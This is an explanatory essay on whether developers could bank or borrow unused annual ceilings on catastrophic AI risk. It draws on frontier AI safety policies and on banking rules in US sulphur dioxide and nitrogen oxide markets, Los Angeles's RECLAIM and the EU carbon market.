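# Banking and borrowing unused annual allowances of catastrophic AI risk

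## Annual risk ceilings and the unused part of them

An annual ceiling on catastrophic AI risk is the highest probability of catastrophe, as estimated in advance, that a developer may impose in one year. A regulator could set the ceiling, or a developer could adopt its own. If the ceilings fall fast enough from year to year, they add up to a finite total, called the cumulative budget, which is the most catastrophic risk the developer may ever impose.

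A developer's estimated risk is the assessed probability of catastrophe from its activity that year. This estimate will often be below the developer's annual ceiling, and the difference is its unused allowance. The unused allowance can expire at the end of the year, or the developer can carry it forward, which is called banking. The accumulated allowance is the developer's bank. Borrowing means using part of a later year's allowance now and taking on a duty to use less in that year. The authorities that oversee pollution markets, fuel-economy rules and radiation limits have each had to decide what happens to unused allowances. The question is still hypothetical for AI, since no regulator or developer appears to run a scheme of annual ceilings on the probability of catastrophe.

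A probability of catastrophe means little without a threshold for how severe an event must be to count. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, set that threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses those laws as a benchmark. OpenAI's safety policy sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A ceiling of 1% a year would be far stricter under the states' definition than under OpenAI's, because many more events would count against it.

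### A falling series with a finite sum

Other industries already use annual limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the British nuclear regulator, which treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Such a limit stays the same every year, so the total risk it allows keeps growing. That may be tolerable for a plant with a known working life, but it is harder to accept for an irreversible catastrophe, because a flat 1% annual ceiling, used in full for a century, allows a 63% chance that the catastrophe happens.

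Lowering the ceiling every year does not by itself limit the total risk allowed. If the ceilings are 1%, then a half of 1%, a third, a quarter and so on, their sum passes 2% in the fourth year and eventually passes any figure, though it needs more than 12,000 years to reach 10%. If the ceiling halves each year instead, from 1% to 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, the running total is 1%, 1.5%, 1.75%, 1.875%, and it approaches 2% without reaching it. The amount left for all future years then always equals the ceiling of the year just ended, so 1% remains after year one and 0.125% after year four.

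These figures are meant to keep the arithmetic simple, not to suggest what level of risk is tolerable. A 1% annual chance of catastrophe is a hundred times the British limit on one person's annual risk of death, and a catastrophe would harm many people at once.

If a developer's estimated risk is 0.4% in the first year, 0.2% in the second and 0.1% in the third, it uses 40% of its ceiling each year.

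| Year | Annual ceiling | Estimated risk | Unused allowance | Bank at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.1% | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| 4, with full banking | 0.125% | up to 1.175% | none | 0% |

Without banking, the developer may impose a risk of 0.125% in year four. With full banking, it may add the 1.05% it has saved and impose 1.175%, which is 9.4 times that year's ceiling and more than year one's. Its four-year total would then be 1.875%, the sum of the first four ceilings, so it would still be within its budget.

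Full borrowing goes further by letting the developer use the whole 2% in year one. The developer would then have to keep its risk at zero in every later year, which a company with systems already in use could hardly do. If it borrowed only in year four, after the three careful years in the table, it could impose 1.3% at once, again leaving nothing for later years.

Neither banking nor borrowing raises the cumulative budget, but banking can raise the risk that people actually bear. A developer that used 40% of every annual ceiling forever and let the rest lapse would impose a total risk of 0.8%. If it banked the rest and eventually used it, the total could reach 2%. These figures assume that surviving a year does not renew the budget; whether it should is a separate dispute.

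A rule-maker that allows banking can also limit it. It can cancel saved allowance after a fixed number of years (expiry), restrict or penalise heavy use in one year (a withdrawal limit), or shrink the bank by a fixed fraction each year (decay). These rules most affect a developer that saves for a capability jump, which is a large increase in what AI systems can do, made in one step instead of several tested ones.

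### Adding yearly risks and multiplying them

Adding yearly probabilities is a shortcut. The true chance of a catastrophe at some point over several years comes from multiplying the chances of getting through each of them. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the yearly risks, each one the probability of catastrophe in that year given that none has happened before, the combined probability is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

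The risk of catastrophe over two years is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, where p₁ is the risk in year one and p₂ is the risk in year two if no catastrophe has happened yet. Simply adding p₁ and p₂ overstates the total by p₁p₂, because it counts the year-two risk even when the catastrophe has already happened in year one. With ceilings of 1% and 0.5%, the sum is 1.5% and the true figure is 1.495%.

The error from adding annual probabilities stays small over the whole series. A developer that used every ceiling in full, forever, would impose a combined probability of 1.9867%, which is 0.0133 percentage points below the sum of 2%. On the path in the table, with 1.175% in year four, the sum is 1.875% and the combined probability is 1.865%. The sum never understates the combined risk, and it overstates it by at most half the square of the sum. The shortcut fails for large risks. Five years at 20% add up to 100%,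 while the true chance of catastrophe is 67%.

The product also shows why the budget has to be finite. As long as no single year's risk is 100%, the chance of getting through all future years without a catastrophe is above zero if the yearly risks have a finite sum, and zero if they don't. Keeping to a cumulative budget of 2% gives at least a 98% chance of never suffering a catastrophe from this source, provided the yearly figures are right.

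### An estimate in place of a measurement

Risk differs from pollution on that proviso. An instrument in a power station's chimney records how much sulphur dioxide the station emits, so at the end of the year the operator and the regulator can subtract the total from the allowance. Nobody can measure a year's probability of catastrophe in this way. If the year passes without a catastrophe, the developer still has only the estimate it began with, perhaps with better reasons for or against it.

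Several years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that a developer's risk estimates are correct. If the developer in the example underestimated its risks by a factor of ten, so that the true risks were 4%, 2% and 1%, the probability of three years without catastrophe would still have been 93%, compared with 99% if its estimates were correct. Someone who began undecided between the two possibilities should therefore barely change their view. But if the higher risks were the true ones, the developer has already imposed a total risk of close to 7%, more than three times its cumulative budget for all time, while its accounts show 1.05% in banked allowance.

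A much smaller error would be enough to leave nothing to save. The developer's estimated risk was 40% of each ceiling, so true risks 2.5 times as high as the estimates would have used up all three ceilings exactly.

Errors of that size are common even in estimates of harm that has already happened. Anterola and colleagues use an early 2026 estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage as their baseline, about $500 billion a year with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI for 2024 were $16.6 billion. The probabilities of unprecedented events are even harder to estimate, and Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable". They also warn that a limit on estimated risk may give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Banking would strengthen that incentive, because every understated year would add to the allowance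 for later years.

### What developers use at present

Most frontier developers do not state what probability of catastrophe they would accept. They instead set capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make an AI system too dangerous without further safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the resulting rules "if-then commitments": if tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the developer must take certain measures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies that companies had published (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). OpenAI's policy, for instance, has a threshold for a model that gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its Astra model could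 find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and therefore placed it at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which calls for stronger safeguards.

A rule of this form applies to each model rather than each year, so there is no unused annual allowance to bank. A developer that keeps one model well below the threshold gets no credit towards its next model.

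In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, scored twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that no company expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI gave figures for severe harm, but the reviewers could not tell what chance of such harm it would accept. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a threshold for misuse of more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage, but this too is a severity without a probability. No company documented how it arrived at its tolerance. The review graded what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and several have since revised their policies. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*,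 Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) still found capability thresholds to be the most common test of whether a risk is acceptable.

An annual ceiling on catastrophe needs a single figure that combines the different kinds of risk, and two further practices in these policies would make that figure hard to produce. Developers tend to judge each kind of risk separately, with different thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Ziosi and colleagues also found that rules for combining these judgements into an overall one are often absent or only implicit.

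Many developers also judge a new model by the risk it adds to what is already available. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most policies compare new models with existing AI systems, which can make rising danger look like acceptable progress. If each model is slightly more dangerous than the one before, every model may pass while the total risk climbs. A cumulative budget would add up these increases.

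The law does not push developers to use probabilities either. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers defined by what models can do, with risk estimates as an optional addition. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 proposal for shared safety standards, also argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

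Koessler and colleagues explain why capability thresholds are favored over limits on risk, and they mostly accept the reasons. A limit on risk is more principled, because it directly reflects what society cares about and makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it is running is acceptable. But a company can test a model's abilities with far more confidence than it can estimate the chance of a disaster. They advise defining risk limits, using them to help set capability thresholds, and then making decisions mainly by those thresholds. Risk limits should gain weight if estimates improve. An annual ceiling with a bank would rely much more heavily on risk estimates, since it treats them as precise enough to save and spend.

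Anterola and colleagues come closest to a yearly quantity by trying to translate the companies' thresholds into expected annual harm. For each route to an attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a success causes. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, add up the routes, and adjust for how widely the developer releases the model. The product of the first two factors is the expected number of successful attacks per year. When successes are rare and independent, this nearly equals the probability of at least one. So a version of the method that counted only catastrophic attacks could in principle produce the annual probability needed for a ceiling.

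An annual ceiling on catastrophic risk is still some way from practical use. Expected harm in dollars differs from the probability of catastrophe. A certain loss of $1 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion have the same expected harm, but only the second carries a small chance of catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues describe all their parameter values for cyberattacks as their own illustrative assumptions. They abandoned expected harm for the automation of AI research and proposed a threshold based on the speed of AI progress instead. They found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons.

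## Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide allowances for US power plants

US power plants have been able to bank allowances for sulphur dioxide since 1995. Burning coal releases this gas, which makes rain acidic. Congress set up the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to reduce these emissions. Each year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a fixed number of allowances, each permitting the release of one ton. After the year ends, every plant must hand in enough allowances to cover its emissions. Plants can sell spare allowances or keep them for any later year, but they cannot use a later year's allowances early.

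The sulphur dioxide cap took effect in two phases. From 1995 to 1999 it applied only to large plants with high emission rates, and EPA gave them 38.1 million allowances. From 2000 it applied to almost every plant burning fossil fuel, and it allowed less than half as much sulphur dioxide per unit of fuel as before. Companies knew years ahead that cuts would become more expensive, so they made extra cuts early. *The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking in the U.S. Acid Rain Program* (Ellerman and Montero, 2005) reports that companies had banked 11.65 million allowances by the end of 1999, or 30% of all those issued. They had cut emissions by about 21 million tons, roughly twice what the cap required.

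Few analysts had foreseen a bank of that size. Early forecasts ranged from 2 to 10 million tons, and one consulting firm caused a stir in 1995 by predicting 15 million. The plants began to use the bank once the tighter cap took effect. Ellerman and Montero write that plants drew 3.7 million allowances from it between 2000 and 2002, but their yearly figures add up to 3.2 million.

### Why the price of an allowance rises with interest

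Suppose a plant would emit 100 tons a year if it did nothing. Cutting the first ton costs $10, and each further ton costs $10 more than the one before. The plant receives 80 allowances in year one and 40 in year two. Without banking, it must cut 20 tons in year one, the last of which costs $200, and 60 tons in year two, the last of which costs $600.

The plant could emit the same 120 tons for less money. Cutting one more ton in year one, for about $200, would save an allowance and avoid a $600 cut in year two. The plant should keep shifting cuts to year one until the last ton costs only slightly more in year two than in year one, with the difference equal to the interest it could earn by keeping its money for a year. At 5% interest, the cheapest plan is to cut 39 tons in year one and 41 in year two, with the last ton costing about $390 and then $410. The plant banks 19 allowances and still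 emits 120 tons over the two years. Its total cost, in year-one money, falls from about $19,100 to $15,600.

The same reasoning applies to the price in a market with many plants. If companies expected the price of an allowance to rise faster than the rate of interest, they would buy allowances now to hold, which would push up today's price. If they expected it to rise more slowly, they would sell allowances and earn interest on the money. Both moves stop being profitable only when the price is expected to rise at the rate of interest. The economist Harold Hotelling worked out this rule in 1931 for mine owners deciding when to dig up a fixed amount of ore. Jonathan Rubin showed in 1996 that it also holds for pollution allowances when companies can bank and borrow them freely. *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits* (Hasegawa and Salant, 2015) reviews Rubin's model and later ones.

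Rubin also showed that when companies want to borrow allowances and cannot, the price rises more slowly than interest, or even falls. Suppose the plant received its allowances in the opposite order, 40 in the first year and 80 in the second. If it could borrow, it would move 21 allowances from the second year to the first, and the last ton cut would cost $390 and then $410, as before. If it may not borrow, it must cut 60 tons and then 20, and the cost of the last ton falls from $600 to $200. A ban on borrowing costs companies nothing when caps tighten over time, because they then want to save allowances.

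### Whether power companies banked too much

For several years most observers, Ellerman and Montero among them, thought the sulphur dioxide bank was too big. Analysts had expected allowances to sell for about $250, but the first EPA auction, in 1993, cleared at $131, and by early 1996 the price was under $70. Emissions were lower than forecast because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from the western states cheaper in the Midwest. By then many companies had already installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gases, or signed contracts for several years of low-sulphur coal. They seemed to have cut emissions by more than they would have chosen to, and to have banked the spare allowances because they had no better use for them.

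To check this, Ellerman and Montero calculated how large the bank would have been each year if plants had minimised their total costs. Their model takes the caps, the cost of cutting emissions, the expected growth of emissions without the programme and the interest rate, and finds the path on which the allowance price rises at the interest rate until the bank runs out. With emissions growing at 0.65% a year and an interest rate of 4% after inflation, both plausible expectations in the early 1990s, the model's bank closely matched the actual one through 1999.

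A high interest rate makes saving allowances less attractive and the ideal bank much smaller. *The Temporal Efficiency of SO2 Emissions Trading*, an earlier version of the study by Ellerman and Montero, attributes the impression of excessive banking partly to the use of too high a rate. Allowance prices hardly moved with the stock market, so holding allowances added little to an investor's overall risk, and a rate close to that on government bonds was appropriate.

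The low emissions also had little effect on the bank. A company saves allowances because it expects later cuts to cost more than current ones, and lower emissions make both cheaper. When Ellerman and Montero raised or lowered starting emissions by 20% in their model, the 1995 price ranged from $54 to $162, but the bank at the end of 1999 stayed between 11.1 and 12.1 million allowances. Companies also had more room to adjust than observers had assumed. Scrubbers were hard to undo, but plants could buy less low-sulphur coal when allowances were cheap and more when the price recovered. Ellerman and Montero warn that this stability depended on which plants the first phase included. In other markets a loose cap can enlarge the bank, as it did in the EU carbon market.

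This test was fairly lenient, because Ellerman and Montero treated growth rates from 0% to 1.25% and interest rates from 3% to 5% as reasonable, and banks of quite different sizes fit somewhere in those ranges. They claim only that the saving was "reasonably efficient". The match was worse after 1999. In their model, updated for falling interest rates, plants use 4.35 million banked allowances in the first three years of the tighter cap, well above either of their figures for actual use. They suggest that companies had come to expect higher emissions and perhaps a stricter cap, and so kept more of their banked allowances.

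The finding is still useful for judging other kinds of banks. Companies that had badly misjudged the market built up roughly the right reserve, and their mistakes showed up in the price of allowances. But instruments had measured every ton they saved. The amount of unused risk in an AI risk bank would itself be a forecast, so a forecasting error would make the balance wrong.

### How later rules changed the value of the bank

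As some companies had expected, EPA proposed a stricter cap. Its Clean Air Interstate Rule would cut the sulphur dioxide cap by about two-thirds in two steps from 2010, and the price of an allowance tripled during 2004. The rule covered 28 eastern states and the District of Columbia. Holland and Moore (2012) explain in *Market Design in Cap and Trade Programs* that the rule made the cut by changing how much pollution an allowance covered. For each ton it emitted, a plant would have to hand in two allowances issued for 2010 to 2014, or 2.86 issued for later years.

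The two-for-one rule made the existing bank more valuable, because an allowance issued before 2010 would still cover a full ton, as much as two issued in 2010. EPA had good reason to let companies keep their saved allowances. If it had planned to cancel them, companies would have used them up in the last years of the old cap, and emissions would have jumped just before the stricter limit began.

In July 2008 a federal appeals court struck down the rule, partly because EPA had no authority to change what an Acid Rain allowance was worth. In December the court let the rule stand until EPA could replace it. The replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule of 2011, set up two separate sulphur dioxide markets, one with 16 states and the other with 7. EPA issued new allowances for them, and plants could not use their banked Acid Rain allowances in either market. Further lawsuits delayed the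 start until 2015. The banked allowances remained usable only under the original national cap, and emissions had by then fallen well below it.

Fraas and Richardson's *Banking on Allowances* describes how EPA repeatedly revised or replaced its markets, and each time had to decide what to do with the allowances companies had saved. Changes to the sulphur dioxide rules alone wiped out about $3 billion of the value of power companies' allowances, according to Power Magazine's report of their work. *The Mixed History of EPA Management of Banked Emissions Allowances*, published by their employer, the research institute Resources for the Future, adds that upsetting expectations in this way makes prices unstable and damages regulators' credibility.

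The value of banked allowances therefore depends on future rules. Companies that cut emissions early lost money when the rules changed, which gives them less reason to cut early next time. A regulator could avoid this by promising never to devalue banked allowances, but it could then have to honour them even after learning that the pollution was worse than it had thought.

### Why regulators rarely allow borrowing

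In Rubin's model borrowing is as useful as banking, but in practice it is much rarer. Holland and Moore compared nine emissions markets and found that most allowed banking with few limits, while borrowing was usually banned or tightly restricted. They think the reason may be credibility. If companies borrow heavily, they have few allowances left for later years, when the price soars and the regulator has to issue more allowances or relax the rules. Companies that expect this rescue have a reason to borrow even more. In the extreme, with unlimited borrowing, nobody cuts emissions and allowances cost nothing until the regulator intervenes. Unlimited banking does not have this problem, because companies have already made the cuts behind each saved allowance.

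A developer that borrowed its whole risk budget in the first year would be in the same position as those companies. Its regulator would have to choose between shutting down the developer's systems and forgiving the debt.

Some programs allow limited borrowing, sometimes under another name. Acid Rain plants settle their accounts once a year, so during the year they can emit more than they hold allowances for, which Hasegawa and Salant count as borrowing within the year. The carbon market of the north-eastern states settles every three years. California also uses three-year periods, but it requires companies to hand in allowances for 30% of their emissions each year. The Waxman-Markey climate bill, which passed the US House of Representatives but never became law, would have gone further by letting a company cover up to 15% of its yearly emissions with allowances from the next five years. Borrowing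 from the next year would have been interest-free, while borrowing from two to five years ahead would have carried 8% interest for each year between the two dates. A company using a 2016 allowance in 2012 would have had to give up a further 0.32 of an allowance.

### Harm from a total and harm from a peak

Rubin's result describes the timing that suits companies, but whether it suits everyone else depends on how the pollution does its harm. In 1997 Catherine Kling and Rubin considered a pollutant whose harm in any year depends only on that year's emissions. If neither the cost of cutting nor the harm from a ton changes over time, the best plan for society is to cut the same amount every year. Companies that can bank and borrow freely prefer to pay later, so they emit too much in the early years and too little in the late ones. At 5% interest the price of an allowance doubles about every 14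 years. If the cost of cutting the last ton rises in proportion to the amount cut, as it does for the plant in the example, the yearly cuts double too.

Kling and Rubin proposed an exchange rate between years to correct this. A company that banked one allowance would get 1.05 back a year later, and a company that borrowed one would owe 1.05. Companies would then gain nothing by waiting to cut emissions, and the allowance price would stay level. The plant in the example, which gets 80 allowances in the first year and 40 in the second, would cut about 39.5 tons each year.

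But it would no longer emit exactly 120 tons. It would bank 19.5 allowances and get 20.5 back, so its total would rise to 121. If its allowances came in the opposite order, it would borrow, repay with interest and emit 119. A scheme that aims at a fixed total cannot allow interest on savings, because each year of saving adds to the total. It can allow rates that shrink savings or enlarge debts. Decay, which reduces a bank by a fixed fraction each year, is one such exchange rate.

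The best exchange rate between years depends on the pollutant. If a ton does the same harm whenever a plant emits it, one-for-one banking is right, because companies can choose the cheapest timing without making anyone worse off. If harm grows faster than emissions, uneven emissions do more harm than steady ones with the same total. For example, if a year's harm is the square of its emissions, two years at 60 tons give a harm of 7,200, while years of 80 and 40 tons give 8,000.

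Many pollutants fall between these cases because they build up and slowly break down. In 2001, Paul Leiby and Rubin worked out that companies should cut these emissions until the last ton cut costs as much as all the future harm it would have done, with later harm counting for less. The discount rate is the interest rate plus the rate at which the pollutant breaks down. At 8% a year, harm done ten years from now counts for a bit under half as much as the same harm today. Leiby and Rubin also included harm from each year's emissions and showed that an exchange rate could still lead companies to the best outcome.

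But to set that rate, the regulator would have to know how harm changes from year to year and what it costs companies to cut emissions. Leiby and Rubin point out that a regulator with this knowledge could instead issue the right number of allowances each year and ban banking and borrowing. Andrew Yates and Mark Cronshaw (2001) considered a regulator that does not know companies' costs. In their two-year model, banking and borrowing are worthwhile if the harm from an extra ton rises more slowly with emissions than the cost of cutting an extra ton rises with cuts. If harm rises faster, society loses more from badly timed pollution than companies save.

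When yearly risks are small, the probability of a catastrophe over several years is almost exactly their sum. If the estimates are right, concentrating risk in one year is barely worse than spreading the same risk over several. A limit on how much banked AI risk a developer can use at once therefore needs some other justification, such as the unreliability of estimates made just before a capability jump.

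### A withdrawal limit for nitrogen oxides

Nitrogen oxides help to form ozone, the main component of smog, which is worst on hot summer days. From 1999 to 2002, nine north-eastern states and the District of Columbia ran a market in nitrogen oxide allowances that covered only May to September. Plants could bank unused allowances, but they were likely to need them most in a hot summer, when people use more electricity and ozone is already high. The states therefore limited withdrawals from the bank, a rule they called progressive flow control. EPA's *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004) explains how the limit worked and assesses the results.

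The limit took effect when the total bank passed 10% of a season's budget. The states chose 10% after estimating how much extra coal, oil and gas power they might need if nuclear plants had to shut down temporarily. Above that level, EPA divided 10% of the budget by the total bank to find the share of each plant's banked allowances that could still cover one ton each. The plant had to hand in two of its remaining banked allowances for each ton.

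In EPA's example, the budget is 300,000 allowances and the bank is 35,000. The share of banked allowances that plants can use at full value is 10% of the budget (30,000) divided by the bank, or 86%. A plant with 1,000 banked allowances can use 860 of them to cover one ton each. The other 140 cover half a ton each, so all 1,000 cover 930 tons.

The penalty grows with the size of the bank. If plants across the region had saved 120,000 allowances, the full-value share would fall to 25%, and the same 1,000 allowances would cover 625 tons. Using the whole bank in one summer would cover 75,000 tons, so emissions could reach 375,000 tons, 25% above the budget, compared with 40% above it without the limit. The rule discouraged heavy withdrawals but didn't forbid them, and each further allowance in the bank still allowed another half ton of emissions.

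The full-value share was the same for every plant, however much it had banked. A company could not know the share when it decided how much to bank, because the share depended on how much all the others banked. When EPA designed a larger market for the eastern states, it considered setting a separate share for each plant or capping how much each could bank. It kept the regional method to preserve the incentive to make extra cuts and to avoid changing the rules for the north-eastern plants.

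The bank passed the 10% mark in the first season and kept growing.

| Season | Bank at the start | Share usable at one for one | Allowances used at two for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43,585 | 50% | 1,822 |
| 2001 | 60,589 | 36% | 9,874 |
| 2002 | 78,746 | 27% | 14,809 |

At the end of 2002 the bank held 94,163 allowances, more than 40% of a season's budget. Emissions stayed below the budget every summer, so the rush of withdrawals that the states feared did not happen. EPA did not credit the limit for this, because too many other things were changing.

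Plants nevertheless used more than 26,000 allowances at half value in summers when the region as a whole had allowances to spare. EPA attributed about 90% of these to expiry. A larger eastern market was about to replace the north-eastern one, and the states had agreed to give plants some new allowances in exchange for banked ones. But no state counted allowances from 1999, Pennsylvania also excluded those from 2000, and Maryland did not count banked allowances at all. Companies holding excluded allowances had to use them by the end of 2002, sell them to a plant in a state that would count them, or lose them. Each old allowance still covered half a ton of emissions, so using it let a plant keep more of its newer ones. The expiry rule therefore led plants to make the withdrawals that flow control was supposed to discourage.

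Plants used the remaining 2,600 or so allowances in 55 transactions, more than half of which involved fewer than ten allowances each. Some plants probably decided that finding a better deal for so few allowances was not worth the trouble. Industrial plants produced about 6% of emissions but accounted for roughly a quarter of this group. Their owners typically had one plant and little trading experience, while a power company could move savings between its plants to avoid the penalty. The amounts came to less than 0.5% of all the allowances that plants handed in over the three years.

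Critics also argued that the limit had the wrong target, because smog depends on emissions on particular days and a rule about the season's total does not stop a plant from running at full capacity on the hottest afternoon. EPA accepted the point but noted that the seasonal budget had still helped. Among the plants for which it had daily data, both average and peak daily emissions were about 30% lower in 2002 than in 1997 and 1998. EPA kept flow control in the larger market, where the bank regularly passed the 10% mark, according to Holland and Moore. The Clean Air Interstate Rule ended flow control after 2009.

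### Los Angeles without a bank

Regulators in Los Angeles had the same worry about nitrogen oxides, and they banned banking altogether. Their market, the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM), opened in 1994 and covers nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide from power plants and factories. Its designers feared that companies would save allowances and use many of them in one year, which would delay the area's progress towards its air-quality standards. They did not allow borrowing either.

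The rules do allow a little flexibility. Each allowance is valid for twelve months, but some run from January to December and others from July to June, and a company can use either kind. A company that runs short in the autumn can therefore buy allowances that last until the following June. Staggered dates like these prevented price spikes in laboratory experiments that Dale Carlson and colleagues reported in 1993, when the market was being designed.

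In Los Angeles, unused nitrogen oxide allowances expired, so they could not prevent a price spike. Regulators issued more allowances than companies needed in the early years, but the cap fell each year and by about 2000 had reached the level of actual emissions. California's electricity crisis began in the summer of 2000, and gas-fired power plants around Los Angeles ran far more than usual. The price of an allowance rose more than tenfold. In 2001 the regulators took the large power plants out of the market and ordered them to install pollution controls.

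The electricity crisis and the falling cap caused the shortage, and both would have happened even with banking. The lack of a bank made the shortage much more expensive. Companies could not save their early surplus for 2000. This also kept the early price low, so they had little reason to install controls, which can take years to plan and build. In the Acid Rain Program, companies that expected a tighter cap could profit by cutting emissions early, and many did. Companies in RECLAIM also knew that the cap would fall, but they had almost nothing to gain by cutting early.

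A bank as large as the one the north-eastern states had by 2002 could have covered a big rise in power plant emissions for a year and kept the price down. But the plants would have used it in the summer and autumn of 2000, adding nitrogen oxides to the air in Los Angeles during the smog season, which was the problem the designers were worried about.

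## Surplus allowances in the EU carbon market

The European Union did not let companies bank allowances from the first phase of its carbon market into the second. It allowed unlimited banking from the second phase onward, then spent years reducing the surplus that built up. The market, called the Emissions Trading System, opened in 2005 and covers power stations, factories, some flights and, since 2024, ships. As in the American markets, each allowance covers one tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments give some allowances away and auction the rest. The EU sets its caps in phases, which cover 2005 to 2007, 2008 to 2012, 2013 to 2020 and 2021 to 2030.

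### The price collapse of 2006 and 2007

Companies could carry spare allowances from 2005 into 2006 and 2007, but not into 2008. Governments had no reliable emissions records when they set the first caps, so they relied heavily on figures from the companies, which stood to receive more free allowances if their figures were high. The first verified emissions data came out in spring 2006, and emissions for 2005 were about 4% below the number of allowances. The price of an allowance, which had reached about €30, fell by about half within weeks. By the end of 2007 it was a few cents, while allowances for 2008 cost more than €20.

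An allowance that is about to expire has value only if the market as a whole may run short. A company that failed to cover a tonne for 2007 had to pay a €40 fine and still hand in the missing allowance a year later, so the shortfall would have cost it about €60 in total. Late in the phase, companies could do little more to change their emissions, so a trader who thought a shortage was 50% likely would pay about €30 for an allowance, and one who put the chance at 5% would pay €3. Once everyone knew that there were enough allowances, holders were trying to sell before the deadline and hardly anyone had to buy, so even a small surplus brought the price close to zero.

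The collapse also removed the reward for cutting emissions. Factories that had installed better furnaces and those that had received too many allowances were both left with worthless spare allowances, so neither had a reason to keep emissions down for the rest of 2007.

### Banking and borrowing from 2008

The EU allowed unlimited banking of second-phase allowances. When the phase ended, the authorities replaced every spare allowance with a new one for the next phase. Companies could therefore save allowances for later, tighter caps, as in the American sulphur dioxide market.

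A recession followed soon after the new rule. Emissions fell by more than a tenth in 2009, and the price of an allowance fell too. The price was well below €10 in 2015 (Budín 2026, *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*), but it never dropped to a few cents, because companies could use their spare allowances later.

Banking also made the surplus last. If the EU had cancelled spare allowances at the end of 2012, the price would probably have collapsed again, but the next phase would have started without them. Instead, companies carried 1.75 billion allowances into 2013, nearly a year's worth of emissions, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026).

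Companies that receive free allowances can in effect borrow from the next year's, although EU law has no general provision for borrowing. Governments hand out each year's free allowances by the end of June, and companies have until the end of September to cover the previous year's emissions. Before 2024 the two dates were the end of February and the end of April. A factory that is ten allowances short for 2026 can therefore use ten of its free allowances for 2027, cover the resulting gap with allowances for 2028, and so on, without interest. It must make up the shortfall when it covers its emissions for 2030, the last year of the phase, because allowances for 2031 are not valid for them.

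As long as many companies hold spare allowances, one factory's borrowing is small compared with what the others have saved. Borrowing would matter more in a market with no surplus, where many companies could be using the next year's allowances at once. An AI scheme would allow the same kind of borrowing if a developer could settle one year's account after the next year's ceiling had taken effect.

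### How much of the surplus companies had earned

Suppose a factory receives 100 allowances and emits 80 tonnes. It may have installed cleaner equipment, or it may have lost a fifth of its orders. Either way, it banks 20 allowances, and the official records are the same.

Several causes added to the EU surplus at once. The caps for 2008 to 2012 dated from before the financial crisis, so they were too generous for an economy in recession. Governments were subsidising wind and solar power, which reduced emissions from power stations and freed allowances for others. Companies could also cover part of their emissions with international credits from projects that claimed to cut emissions outside the EU. Each credit used left a company with one more allowance to save.

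The Commission, the EU's executive body, attributes the surplus to the recession and the credits without saying how much each contributed, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Companies used about 1.1 billion credits in the second phase. If they had used none and emitted the same amount, they would have carried about 650 million allowances into 2013 instead of 1.75 billion. Credits therefore account for more than 60% of the banked allowances. Companies had paid for the credits, but the emissions cuts behind them took place elsewhere, if at all. The EEB, a federation of environmental groups, says in *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* that such credits often lack environmental integrity.

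The recession alone could account for the other 650 million. Emissions fell by more than 200 million tonnes in 2009 and did not return to their old level before the phase ended, which adds up to more than 800 million tonnes over four years. Some of that fall came from subsidies for renewable power and some from deliberate cuts, but how much can only be estimated, because it depends on what companies would have emitted without a carbon price. The share of the bank that companies earned is therefore a matter of judgement, even though the bank's total size is known exactly.

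### How the Market Stability Reserve works

The EU first tried to shrink the surplus by delaying auctions, holding back 900 million allowances between 2014 and 2016. In 2015 it agreed on a permanent Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019 and uses a formula to adjust the number of allowances for sale.

Each year the Commission calculates how many allowances are in circulation. It starts with the 1.75 billion banked from the second phase, adds the allowances and credits that have entered the market since, and subtracts emissions. At the end of 2025, supply totaled 20.593 billion, and emissions plus a few voluntary cancellations totaled 19.569 billion, leaving 1.023 billion in circulation.

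The Commission then compares this figure with fixed thresholds. Above 1,096 million, it withholds allowances equal to 24% of the figure from auctions over the next twelve months. Between 833 million and 1,096 million, it withholds only the excess over 833 million. Between 400 million and 833 million, it does nothing, since companies need some spare allowances. Power companies, for instance, sell electricity years ahead and buy the allowances for it early. Below 400 million, governments auction an extra 100 million from the reserve.

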